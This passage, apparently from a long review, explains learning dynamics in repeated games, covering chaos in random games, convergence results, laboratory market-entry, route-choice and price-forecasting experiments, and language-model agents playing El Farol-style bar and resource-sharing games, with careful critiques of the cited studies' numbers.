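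In that region, a player might hardly ever use a move for a long time, with its probability falling as low as 10^−72, and then suddenly favour it. Total payoffs alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much like the clustered volatility of financial markets. Galla and Farmer suggest that such bursts may be a general feature of complicated games. But many other mechanisms also produce clustered volatility, including the very fast learners in the corrected Santa Fe stock market.

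The more dimensions the attractor has, the less past data helps with forecasting. Someone who doesn't know the rule can forecast by finding an earlier moment that resembled the present and seeing what happened next. If the attractor has two dimensions, about 100 observations are enough to find a match within a tenth of the range in each dimension. With 20 dimensions, it takes about 10^20. Such motion is deterministic, but it is practically random to anyone who learns only from the record, including the players.

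Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable, meaning that any learning algorithm would end up in high-dimensional chaos. Taken literally, the conjecture is too strong, because Foster and Young's hypothesis testers stay near equilibrium most of the time in any finite game. But in a game with 50 moves per player, they could take impossibly long to get there.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to more players. Simulation soon becomes impractical, because a game with ten players and ten moves each has 10^11 payoffs. They therefore used methods from the physics of disordered materials to calculate where behaviour stops being stable in games with very many moves, and checked the result against small simulations. As the number of players grows, the range of settings in which learning always leads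 to the same fixed point shrinks towards nothing. In zero-sum games with two players, learning becomes chaotic only in the limit of perfect memory or unlimited intensity of choice, whereas with three or more it is chaotic over a whole range of settings.

Not every large group is chaotic. When payoffs are positively correlated, learning outside the stable range usually leads to one of several fixed points, but it is hard to predict which one.

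### Who gains and who loses

Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, made that difficulty their subject. Each of *N* agents repeatedly chooses +1 or −1, for example to raise or lower production. For every pair of agents, a fixed random number sets how much the choice of one helps or harms the other. Agent *i*'s reward for choosing +1 is

*R*_i = *J*_i1*S*_1 + *J*_i2*S*_2 + … + *J*_iN*S*_N,

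where *S*_j is agent *j*'s choice and *J*_ij is the effect of *j* on *i*. Choosing −1 earns the opposite amount. If *J*_ij is positive, *i* gains by matching *j*, and if it is negative, *i* gains by differing.

Some wishes conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben want to match, Ben and Carol want to match, but Ana and Carol want to differ. None of the eight possible sets of choices satisfies all three pairs. With 100 agents there are about 10^30 sets of choices and a huge number of compromises, many about equally good.

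The agents keep a running average of past rewards and favour the choice that has done better. When most relationships are mutual, the agents can settle on a compromise that is much better than random choice but worse than the best arrangement, which only a central planner with enormous computing power could find. As relationships become more one-sided, so that one agent gains where the other loses, the fixed points become unstable. The agents' intentions first change chaotically and eventually follow near-cycles. A little randomness in the choices improves the group's result because it helps it escape poor compromises.

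A small change in one relationship, or in the starting point, can send the group to a completely different compromise with about the same average reward. An observer who knows the relationships only approximately could therefore forecast the group's average reward but not which members will do well. Knowing the general pattern better would not help, because which members do well depends on the exact numbers.

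Garnier-Brun and colleagues find that long memory helps agents to settle, which seems to contradict Galla and Farmer. The difference comes largely from how the two models score past payoffs. Galla and Farmer's players add them up, so a steady payoff of 1 per round builds up to a score of 1/α. If α falls from 0.1 to 0.01, scores become ten times larger, and the players choose as sharply as if β had risen tenfold. These sharper choices may be what destabilises them. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' agents average their rewards, so a longer memory only smooths out recent events.

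### When learning does converge

Results for random games show what is typical when nothing is known about the structure of the payoffs, but in most real situations the payoffs have some structure. In a random payoff table, charging $1.00 and charging $1.01 can have completely unrelated results. At the bar, by contrast, a person's payoff depends only on how many others go, and it falls as that number rises.

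Economists have proved that learning converges in several classes of games. One is dominance-solvable games, where players can find the solution by repeatedly ruling out moves that are always worse than another. Another is potential games, where a single quantity improves whenever one player switches to a better move. Congestion games, including the two roads, are potential games. If drivers switch one at a time, or the whole crowd takes small enough steps, that quantity keeps improving until they reach equilibrium. The crowd at *a* = 20 fails to converge only because everyone moves at once and too far.

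*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) sorts all games with two players and two moves by how the players rank their payoffs. Of the 16 possible orderings, twelve are dominance-solvable, and two have a pair of equilibria without randomness, like the drivers' choice of side or the one-seat bar. Players who learn quickly converge in these 14, but in the last two, which work like matching pennies, their play cycles or even becomes chaotic. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that a player who noticed such a cycle could exploit it, which might make it disappear, though the effort of noticing it and the spread of competing forecasts could keep the motion complicated.

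If payoffs are independent random numbers, all 16 orderings are equally likely, so two players who take turns switching to their best reply reach an equilibrium in seven games out of eight. They are less likely to reach one when there are more moves. In a game with 50 moves each, every new best reply is equally likely to be any of the 50. The players stop if one of them is already making the best reply, but they start to cycle if it is a move that player made earlier. The chance that they stop is about 23%. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) found that these cycles predict how often six well-known learning rules fail to converge, and that they dominate in complicated, competitive games.

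Whether play settles can depend on the order in which players move. According to *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021), players who switch to their best replies in a fixed rotation almost never reach an equilibrium in large random games. Choosing who moves next at random breaks up cycles that a fixed rotation would preserve. With more than two players, play then reaches an equilibrium in almost all large games that have one in which no player randomises.

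Learning slowly is the most general remedy for overcorrection. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) reports that two players using a form of multiplicative weights converge in every symmetric game with two moves, given a suitable step size. However, the suitable size depends on how many agents are learning. In the road model, doubling the traffic roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that if travel times rise with the *p*-th power of traffic, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/*N*^*p*, so with *p* = 2, doubling the traffic cuts the rate to a quarter. Drivers who do not know how many others are learning cannot tell what rate is safe. Slower learning also takes longer to correct errors. With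 *b* = 0.6, a crowd at *a* = 0.1 needs about 95 rounds to reduce a small error to a tenth of its size, while at *a* = 5 it needs fewer than two.

The details of the rule also matter. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares multiplicative weights, imitation of more successful agents, and a biological model of selection. All three become the same process when the steps are infinitely small, but with steps of ordinary size they can behave very differently, even in simple games. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) shows that populations in anti-coordination games can become chaotic through imitation or direct comparison of payoffs if the time between revisions is long enough.

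Small steps do not always prevent chaos. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that bid for online advertisements and adjust their bids to earn a required return on spending. It proved that a suitable market of these bidders can imitate Chua's circuit, a well-known chaotic electronic circuit, as closely as desired. The bidders adjust continuously, so overshooting cannot cause the chaos. A numerical test found a positive Lyapunov exponent. The advertisements and minimum prices in the proof were chosen to reproduce the circuit, so the result does not show how often chaos occurs. Simpler markets with two bidders and two advertisements can also be chaotic, but only if the bidders take large steps.

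Making choices more random can restore stability where slow learning does not. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (2026) examines learners that have one component to choose actions and another to judge them. Two such learners behave chaotically in matching pennies, but converge when they get a bonus for keeping their choices varied. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) finds that large populations of varied regret-matching agents can converge to a quantal response equilibrium, in which agents choose better options more often but not always.

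Learning can also be stable in large populations. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) gives a condition under which agents on a network converge to a single equilibrium. The condition depends on how strongly neighbours affect one another and on the shape of the network, but not on the number of agents. In Sanders and colleagues' games, every player's payoff depends on what all the others do. If each agent instead interacts with only a few neighbours, the population can grow without making any one agent's problem harder.

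## Laboratory experiments with people

In laboratory experiments, people make their own choices, for money, in situations much like the bar, whereas the learners in the simulations and proofs followed rules chosen for them. In some experiments, participants decide whether to enter a market or which road to take, and researchers have to infer their hypotheses from those choices. In others, participants state a forecast every round, which makes their hypotheses easier to observe.

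### Entering a market

In a market-entry game, each player decides privately whether to enter a market whose capacity everyone knows. Staying out pays a fixed amount, and entering pays less the more people enter. The number of entrants tends to come close to the equilibrium, although the players cannot communicate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said this looked like magic when he wrote about an early version of the game in 1988.

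Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, tested groups of 20. The capacity *c* changed every round and ranged from 1 to 19. Staying out paid 1 unit, and entering paid 1 + 2(*c* − *e*), where *e* is the number of entrants. If the capacity is 11 and 11 people enter, each earns 1, the same as those who stay out, but a twelfth entrant would earn −1. In equilibrium, either *c* or *c* − 1 people enter.

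Sundali and Seale report in *The Value of Cheap-talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* that entry missed the nearer of these two numbers by an average of 2.1 people over the first ten rounds and 0.8 over the next ten. The average stayed below 1 for the remaining 80. If every player had entered independently with probability *c*/20, the average miss would have been about 1.0. The players therefore did much worse than random entry at first and about as well, or slightly better, afterwards. They did, however, enter more often when capacity was larger, in roughly the right proportion.

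The players did not reach the outcome that was best for the group. With a capacity of 17, the 20 players earn a total of 20 or 52 units in equilibrium, but 164 if only eight or nine enter. Sundali and Seale report that groups in this and similar experiments never moved toward the higher total.

Individual choices looked much less orderly than the totals. In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, Rapoport and colleagues found large differences between players that did not shrink with practice. Some players in these games seem to randomise, while others nearly always make the same choice. In *Coordination and learning behavior in large groups*, Rapoport, Seale and Winter found that total entry was also close to equilibrium when players had different incentives. In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) reviewed the earlier experiments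 and found no evidence that any group had coordinated on any type of equilibrium.

Sundali and Seale also had four new groups of 20 players play 50 rounds and forecast the number of entrants before each decision. Players earned ten cents for a forecast within one of the actual number. When they forecast more entrants than the capacity, they entered 28% of the time, and when they forecast fewer than the equilibrium number, they entered 75% of the time. Most decisions thus followed from the forecast, as in Arthur's model, but about a quarter went against it. The capacity would have been a good forecast, yet at least one player forecast 19 entrants when the capacity was 5.

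Before forecasting, players could announce whether they intended to enter, and everyone saw the totals. In the two groups where announcements were free, players announced that they would enter 69% of the time, and 40% of those announcements were false. In the other two groups, where players paid a small fine for breaking an announcement, 97% of announcements were true and forecasts were more accurate. But entry was not significantly closer to capacity, perhaps because it was already so close that it had little room to improve.

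### Sorting into entrants and non-entrants

Changing the capacity every round makes it hard for players to form lasting habits. In *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998), Erev and Rapoport kept the capacity constant for groups of 12. Entry quickly approached equilibrium even when players had very little information, and players switched less as the game went on. But each session lasted only 20 rounds.

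Duffy and Hopkins argued that this was too short. They proved that two standard learning rules eventually lead to sorting, in which some players always enter and the others never do. The rules are reinforcement learning, where players repeat actions in proportion to what those actions have earned, and a version of fictitious play with some randomness. Under both rules the mixed equilibrium is a saddle point, so play can approach it from some directions and later move away in others. A short experiment could therefore show players moving towards the mixed equilibrium when a longer one would show them sorting.

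To test this, Duffy and Hopkins ran nine groups of six people for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8 and entering paid $8 + $2 × (2.1 − *m*), where *m* is the number of entrants. In an equilibrium without randomness, two people enter and get $8.20 each while the other four get $8. Some groups saw only their own payoffs and did not even know that they were playing against others. Some knew the payoff rule and saw how many people entered. The rest also saw what each numbered player had done. Over the last 50 rounds, entry was as follows:

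| What players saw | Mean entrants in the three groups | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 1.54, 1.86, 2.08 | 1.08, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Payoff rule and number of entrants | 2.04, 2.32, 2.40 | 0.87, 0.55, 0.83 |
| Each player's choice as well | 2.00, 2.06, 2.22 | 0.20, 0.68, 0.67 |

If six players each entered at random with probability 1/3, the number of entrants would have a standard deviation of 1.15. Every group had a lower standard deviation than that. Two of the three groups that saw each player's choice sorted perfectly, with the same two members entering in each of the last 46 rounds in one group and the last 15 in the other. The third sorted for only seven rounds. None of the other six groups finished perfectly sorted.

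Neither learning rule explains why seeing individual choices should help, because both use only payoffs and totals. Seeing who enters probably helps because people learn to stay out when the same two players always enter. A determined player can also build a reputation for entering, which is the strategic teaching that Schipper describes.

A sorted group is as easy to forecast as the minority game in its Nash equilibrium, but large populations may not sort so readily. With six people, there are only 15 ways to choose two entrants, and each player can easily watch the other five. At the bar, there are vastly more ways to choose who goes, and each person would have to watch 99 others.

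### Choosing between two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues ran a longer experiment with larger groups in *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007). In each of 12 sessions, 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. If *n* people took a road, the travel time was 6 + 2*n* on the main road and 12 + 3*n* on the side road. A player earned 40 minus the travel time. In every equilibrium in which players don't randomize, 12 people take the main road and six take the side road, so everyone has a travel time of 30 and earns 10.

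The number of people on the side road averaged almost exactly six but kept fluctuating to the end of every session. Its standard deviation ranged from 1.53 to 1.94 across the 12 sessions, a little below the 2.0 expected if each player had independently chosen the side road with probability 1/3.

Habit probably accounts for part of the difference. On average, between four and five people changed roads each round, compared with eight if everyone had chosen at random. Four of the 216 participants never changed. Players who changed more often tended to earn less. Selten and colleagues conclude that changing roads to earn more did not work on average, but low earnings may also have led people to change roads.

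Some people changed roads after a bad payoff, which Selten and colleagues call the direct response. Others made the contrary response, changing roads after a good payoff, apparently because they expected it to draw a crowd to the road they had just used. Suppose 14 people take the main road and earn 6 each, while four take the side road and earn 16 each. Direct responders on the main road then move to the side road, and contrary responders on the side road move to the main road. Their moves partly cancel out, much like those of crowds and anti-crowds in the minority game.

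Selten and colleagues measured each person's tendency with a coefficient that runs from −1 for purely contrary to +1 for purely direct. Someone who changed roads after 30 of 40 bad payoffs and 10 of 40 good ones would score 0.8. Of the participants who changed roads at least once, 44% scored above 0.5, 14% scored below −0.5, and 42% fell in between.

These types can develop among people who start out alike. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 identical players with four strategies: always take the main road, always take the side road, respond directly, or respond contrarily. Each player chose a strategy with a probability proportional to its starting value plus the payoffs credited to it so far. Chance differences in early results led the players to favour different strategies. Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 sets of starting values, and with one of them the simulation matched the experiment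 on all six statistics they compared, including the size of the fluctuations. Because only one set did so, the match is weak evidence that people learn this way.

In half the groups, people learned the travel time only on the road they had taken, while in the others they learned it for both roads. Information about both roads reduced the fluctuations by a small but statistically significant amount, perhaps because people no longer had to try the other road to find out its travel time.

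The two-road experiment is close to a minority game with sides of unequal size. Chmura and Pitz, two of Selten's co-authors, also ran experiments in which people played the minority game itself. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, a study of language-model agents, Mori and Johnson (2026) summarise the results as oscillations, frequent extreme splits and rare convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Extreme splits are common in small groups even when people choose at random, so they do not by themselves show that people did worse than chance. If nine people chose sides by flipping coins, for example, one side would have two people or fewer in 18% of rounds.

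### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, people only predict a price, and a computer calculates the price from their predictions. This lets researchers observe induction more directly than in the entry and road games. In *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) describe an experiment in Amsterdam with 78 people in 13 markets of six. Each market ran for 50 rounds. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not each other's.

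Some markets had negative feedback, where a higher average forecast lowers the price, as when farmers respond by planting more. Other markets had positive feedback, where a higher average forecast raises the price, as when investors respond by buying. The two rules were

negative: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise,

positive: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. In both markets, if everyone forecast 60, the price was 60 apart from the noise. Participants earned 1,300 points for each forecast, minus 1300/49 times the square of its error, so they earned nothing if the error was 7 or more.

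If all six participants forecast 50, the price with negative feedback is about 69.5, so each forecast is off by 19.5 and earns nothing. With positive feedback the price is about 50.5, so each forecast is off by only 0.5 and earns 1,294 points. Participants in the positive market thus have little reason to drop a shared mistake, because the price ends up close to whatever they all forecast.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, found that prices converged quickly to equilibrium under negative feedback. Under positive feedback, prices tended to swing widely and stay away from equilibrium for long periods. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, report that the negative-feedback markets typically converged within ten rounds. Of the three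 positive-feedback markets they show, one appeared to reach equilibrium by the end after large swings, one kept fluctuating, and one had smaller oscillations slightly above 60.

The same forecasting rule can have very different effects in the two markets. Suppose everyone first forecasts 50, then always forecasts the midpoint between the last price and their own last forecast. In the negative market, the first price is 69.5, so the next forecast is about 59.8 and the next price about 60.2. One correction has removed almost all of the error. In the positive market, the first price is 50.5, so the next forecast is only about 50.2. About 30% of the original error would remain after 50 corrections.

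People used somewhat different rules in the two kinds of market. Colucci and Valori (2014), in *A model of expectations*, quote the patterns that Heemeijer and colleagues found. In negative markets, people typically forecast a price between the last price and the equilibrium price. In positive markets, they combined the last price with their last forecast and added part of the recent trend. On average, they expected about 67% of the latest price change to continue, compared with none in negative markets.

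Following trends can turn a slow recovery into a bubble. Suppose the price in a positive market has risen from 50 to 52, there is no noise, and everyone expects the latest change to repeat in full. The price passes 60 and peaks at 69.4 ten rounds later. It then falls because, above 60, the pricing rule sets the price slightly below the average forecast, which makes each rise smaller than the last. A full wave takes about 29 rounds, and the swings shrink by only 2.4% per round. Noise can keep starting new swings.

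### Switching between simple rules

*Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* (Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse, 2013) suggests why people used different rules. In its model, people choose between an adaptive rule, which partly corrects their last forecast, and a rule that follows trends. They switch towards whichever has been more accurate recently, as Arthur's agents do with their predictors.

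The examples above show why different rules survive in the two markets. In the negative market, a trend follower who saw the price fall from 69.5 to 60.2 would forecast about 51. The next price would be near 60, so the trend follower would earn nothing and have good reason to switch rules. In the positive market, a trend follower who saw the price rise from 61.6 to 63.8 would forecast about 66.1, and the next price would be 65.8. Someone who expected no change would be off by about 2. More people then have reason to follow the trend, and their forecasts strengthen it.

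The model reproduces the contrast between the markets without assuming that different people take part in them. But its rules came from patterns that researchers had already found in the same experiment, so the fit is not an independent prediction. The modellers also had to choose which rules to include, as Arthur did.

The laboratory result does not mean that negative feedback always brings stability. The bar also has negative feedback, because expecting a crowd keeps people away, but attendance in Arthur's simulation never settled. In the price market, a forecast of 60 is correct if everyone shares it, and a small error has only a small effect. At the bar, attendance drops from 100 to zero when everyone's forecast rises from 59 to 60.

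The strength of the feedback also matters. The experimenters set it at 20/21, just below one, so that prices would settle even if everyone forecast that the last price would repeat. If the price moved 1.5 units for every unit of forecast, their forecast errors would grow by half each round. The formula for setting the price stayed the same for all 50 rounds. Real growers and investors face conditions that change while they are learning, which makes it harder to tell a bad forecasting rule from a changed market.

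### People compared with language models

In early 2024, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the price experiment with groups of six agents running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Like people, the agents followed trends under positive feedback but generally not under negative feedback. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 groups converged in about 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 groups in about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 groups produced long bubbles, while GPT-4 groups soon settled slightly above the equilibrium.

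All agents saw the full history of prices, but these results depended on how many of their own earlier answers, including the reasoning, they could see. GPT-4 groups whose members saw only their own latest answer did not converge in either market, while those whose members saw three or five did. Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the convergence times may no longer apply.

The agents also had to explain each forecast. As one GPT-3.5 bubble neared its peak, an agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further but gave a forecast 2.5 euros below its previous one. The lower forecast stopped the rise, which an observer who read only the explanations would have expected to continue. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the high randomness setting they had used.

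*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares people and language models in tasks without interaction. In one task, people who forecast demand from past figures overreacted to recent changes when the environment was stable and underreacted when it was unstable. The models made the same mistakes to different degrees, and on average their decisions were closer to the best possible ones than people's were.

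Language models also seem to vary less than people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that people's forecasting rules were more diverse than those of their language-model agents, even at the highest randomness setting. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that, in an experimental asset market, the errors in people's forecasts for the current round had a standard deviation of 8.7, and the largest exceeded 80 units. One language model's errors had a standard deviation of about 1, and none exceeded 4. A simulation that used this model in place of people would badly underestimate how often extreme forecasts occur.

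## Language-model agents sharing a limited resource

A language model does not learn during a game, because its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed and it keeps no memory between queries. A language-model agent can still reason inductively, because the program running it can include past results in each prompt for the model to search for patterns. Some experiments also add a learning rule outside the model that adjusts how the agent uses the model's forecasts.

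The behaviour of an agent that learns through its prompt can depend heavily on how the programmer presents the past, and the agent has no list of predictors or scoring formula that anyone can read, as Arthur's program does. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 agents running GPT-4o choose 40 times between two equally good roads that became slower as more agents used them. In most versions of the experiment, each road carried about nine agents on average. But the less crowded road carried only about 15% of the agents, or fewer than three, when the prompt contained the full transcript of earlier rounds, including the agent's own replies, compared with about 40% when it contained a short summary of past results.

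If all 18 agents had flipped coins, the less crowded road would have carried about 41% of them. Agents with summaries therefore did about as well as chance over the whole run, and they came closer to an even split as the rounds went on. Agents with full transcripts did far worse than chance and converged little or not at all. After reading the replies, Goodyear and colleagues suspected that the transcripts led agents to react only to the latest round.

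### Ten agents at the bar

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes the bar problem in GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games for testing language models. Ten agents running the same model play 20 rounds, and the researchers repeat the game five times. In each round, an agent who goes to the bar gets 10 points if at most six agents go and nothing if more do, while an agent who stays home always gets 5. In the version that counts towards the benchmark score, agents who stay home do not learn how many went.

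Agents running GPT-3.5 tended to go to the bar in the first round, found it crowded, and then leaned towards staying home. Their attendance fluctuated before gradually steadying. When Huang and colleagues changed the bar's capacity, these agents still went about half the time.

GPT-3.5 nevertheless scored 68.7 out of 100, one of the better results among the 13 models. The score measures how close attendance comes to 60%. If ten agents each decided by flipping a fair coin, they would miss the target of six by about 1.5 people on average, compared with 1.2 if each went with probability 0.6. A model can therefore ignore the capacity without lowering its score much.

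Several larger models scored much lower. In the Llama 3.1 family, the score fell from 75.7 for the smallest model to 59.7 for the middle one and 20.5 for the largest. GPT-4 Turbo scored 23.0. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores of GPT-4 Turbo and the largest Llama model to excessive caution, because agents using these models preferred to stay home. The version of the game used for scoring may have prolonged this, since an agent that never goes cannot discover that there is room. Size was not decisive, however, since GPT-4o averaged 70.0, although its results varied widely between runs.

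### Three or four agents and frequent overload

Mori and Johnson found the opposite failure in 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, each with three or four agents and a resource that could serve one or two of them. The prompt gave the number of agents, the capacity, and attendance over the last five to ten rounds. It also gave most agents a personality, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian.

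The agents were compared with the coin-flip benchmark, in which each agent independently decides at random whether to go. With three agents and one place, each goes with probability 1/3. The probability that nobody goes is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the probability that exactly one goes is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. Overload occurs when two or more go, so its probability is the remaining 7/27, or 25.9%. With four agents and two places, each goes with probability 1/2, so all 16 combinations of choices are equally likely. Exactly three agents go in four of these combinations and all four go in one, so the probability of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

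In the experiments with four agents and two places, overload occurred in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) and 72.5% with larger ones (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Both groups caused overload much more often than the coin-flippers did.

These rates do not show that the agents played badly, because the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff, not to prevent overload. An agent earned +1 for going when there was room or for staying home during an overload, and −1 otherwise. Staying home therefore paid only when the others overloaded the resource. Suppose all four agents go with the same probability *p*. An agent is indifferent between its two choices when the chance that at most one of the other three goes equals the chance that all three go:

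(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³.

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.65, which produces overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, which is close to what independent players would produce in a mixed equilibrium. Only the larger models overloaded it clearly more often than that. Mori and Johnson similarly note that with three agents and one place, the expected number of winners is highest when each agent goes with probability 1/2, but overload then occurs half the time.

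Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents overload the resource because they reason alike and so move together. Agents that each go too often would also overload it, even if they chose independently. In experiments where three agents with larger models shared one place and all had the same personality, the overload rate was 25% for cautious agents, 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents told to expect trends to continue, and 89% for optimists. Yet the correlations between agents' choices were small. Three independent agents who each went 80% of the time would overload the single place in about 90% of rounds, so the optimists could have reached 89% without moving together.

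The comparison of model sizes has other weaknesses, several of which Mori and Johnson acknowledge. The 43 runs varied the number of agents, capacity, model, personalities and method of adding randomness all at once. In some runs, the program reversed 15% of the agents' choices at random, while in others the randomness came from the model's output. The larger and smaller models may therefore have played under different conditions. The two groups of models also differ in age, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for their overload rates.

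The 72.5% overload rate is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Mori and Johnson used a clustering algorithm to sort all 154 agents into three types. One type, which included 19 of the 20 agents in the experiments with four agents and larger models, took part in overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But an overload needs at least three of the four agents, so a rate of 72.5% means that the average agent took part in overload in at least 54% of rounds, and the two figures are unlikely to describe the same runs.

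The paper calls the three types "tribes", although the agents could not communicate or identify one another. The types partly reflect the personalities in the prompts. About three-quarters of the optimists and trend-followers belonged to the type that went most often, and most of the cautious agents belonged to the type that went least often.

### Seven agents at six capacities

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the capacity more systematically. Seven agents ran six small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, which date from 2019 to 2023. Each model received recent attendance as a row of digits and, without reasoning in words, gave probabilities for the next digit. The program used these probabilities to calculate the chance that there would be room. The agents were never given the capacity.

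Each agent also had a disposition *d* between 0 and 1. If the model's forecast gave an 80% chance of room, the agent went with probability

0.8*d* + 0.2(1 − *d*).

An agent with *d* = 1 followed the forecast and went 80% of the time. An agent with *d* = 0.17 mostly did the opposite and went about 30% of the time. Where agents learned, a simple rule outside the model changed *d* over time. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

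| Level | How the agents choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Coin flips with probability capacity ÷ number of agents |
| 2 | Identical models, with learning |
| 3 | Different models, without learning |
| 4 | Different models, with learning |
| 5 | As level 4, with a rule that forms groups |

When capacity was below about half the number of agents, level 1 produced the least overload and level 2 the most. When capacity was above about 60%, levels 4 and 5 almost eliminated overload. Johnson concludes that sophistication hurts when the resource is scarce and helps when it is plentiful, and that the effect reverses when capacity is near half the number of agents.

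Level 1 agents, however, choose at random with a probability set to match the capacity. This gives them information that the other agents lack, so they are not a population of simple learners. Johnson recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations, but to match level 1, that software would need both the number of cars and the number of stations.

A crossover near one half also appears without any models or groups. The table compares seven agents who flip tuned coins with seven who flip fair coins whatever the capacity:

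| Capacity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overload with tuned coins** | 26% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 36% | 34% |
| **Overload with fair coins** | 94% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 6% | 1% |

Choosing by fair coin does worse up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards. Johnson's level 5 agents behaved similarly at the extremes of capacity. With one place, they overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. When capacity was high, only three or four of them went on average, which left at least a third of the places empty when there were six. The low overload at high capacity therefore reflects unused places as well as any skill at coordination.

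Fair coins cannot explain the differences between levels 4 and 5. With two places, adding groups reduced overload by about 12 percentage points. Johnson attributes this to the group sizes, typically three, three and one. If the members of each group act together and the groups act independently, the variance of demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven agents move together. But the program formed these groups, using a coded rule that determined whether agents stayed loyal to a group or left it. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

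In the experiment, level 5 agents who followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds when the resource was most overloaded, with only one place. Most of these wins came from staying away, which counted as a win when the resource was overloaded.

### A bar where agents can talk

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) found that agents formed groups without a coded rule telling them to. They placed 20 agents running GPT-4o at random on a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could stay where it was or move one square. It could also send a message to nearby agents and write a short memory for its next prompt. All the agents started with no memories.

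The prompt described these surroundings but included no task. Agents inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable (fewer than 12 agents present). Agents outside could learn this only from messages, and agents could exchange messages only with others on the same side of the boundary.

In all ten runs, attendance at the bar rose and then tended to settle slightly above the 60% threshold, so the bar was usually a little too crowded. Agents consistently gathered before the bar filled up, and some sent invitations or offered to wait for others. When Takata and colleagues replaced the word "bar" with "library", the agents went individually, without gathering first. The researchers attribute this difference to associations in the model's training data, where people go to bars together.

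Crowding made agents inside the bar less likely to stay put. They did so in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Agents that had been there longer were less likely to leave. Takata and colleagues compare this to people who settle for a good enough result. But the prompt did not reward comfort or rank it above company, so the experiment cannot show whether staying in a crowded bar was a mistake.

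The experiment also cannot show whether conversation kept attendance steady, because the agents moved one square at a time and few could enter or leave at once. In Arthur's bar model, all 100 people choose afresh every week, which allows much larger swings. In an additional run with different starting positions, several groups discussed the crowding and left together, which suggests that conversation can help.

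### Games in which agents settled

Language-model agents have reached stable outcomes more reliably in games where everyone can make the same choice. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents running Gemini Pro in two such games. In a version of the Cournot game, a standard model of competition over quantities, each agent chooses an amount *x* and earns

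*bx* − *xX*,

where *X* is the total that all agents choose and *b* is the value of a unit to that agent. Each unit costs more as the total rises. With two agents and *b* = 15, both choose 5 in the Nash equilibrium and earn 25 each. If both held back to 3.75, they would earn about 28 each.

In the other game, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

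The outcome depended on the prompt. Agents converged to the Nash equilibrium when instructed to maximise their profit in the current round only. When instructed to maximise their total over several rounds, they changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on where they started. Leaving out the number of rounds made their behaviour unstable.

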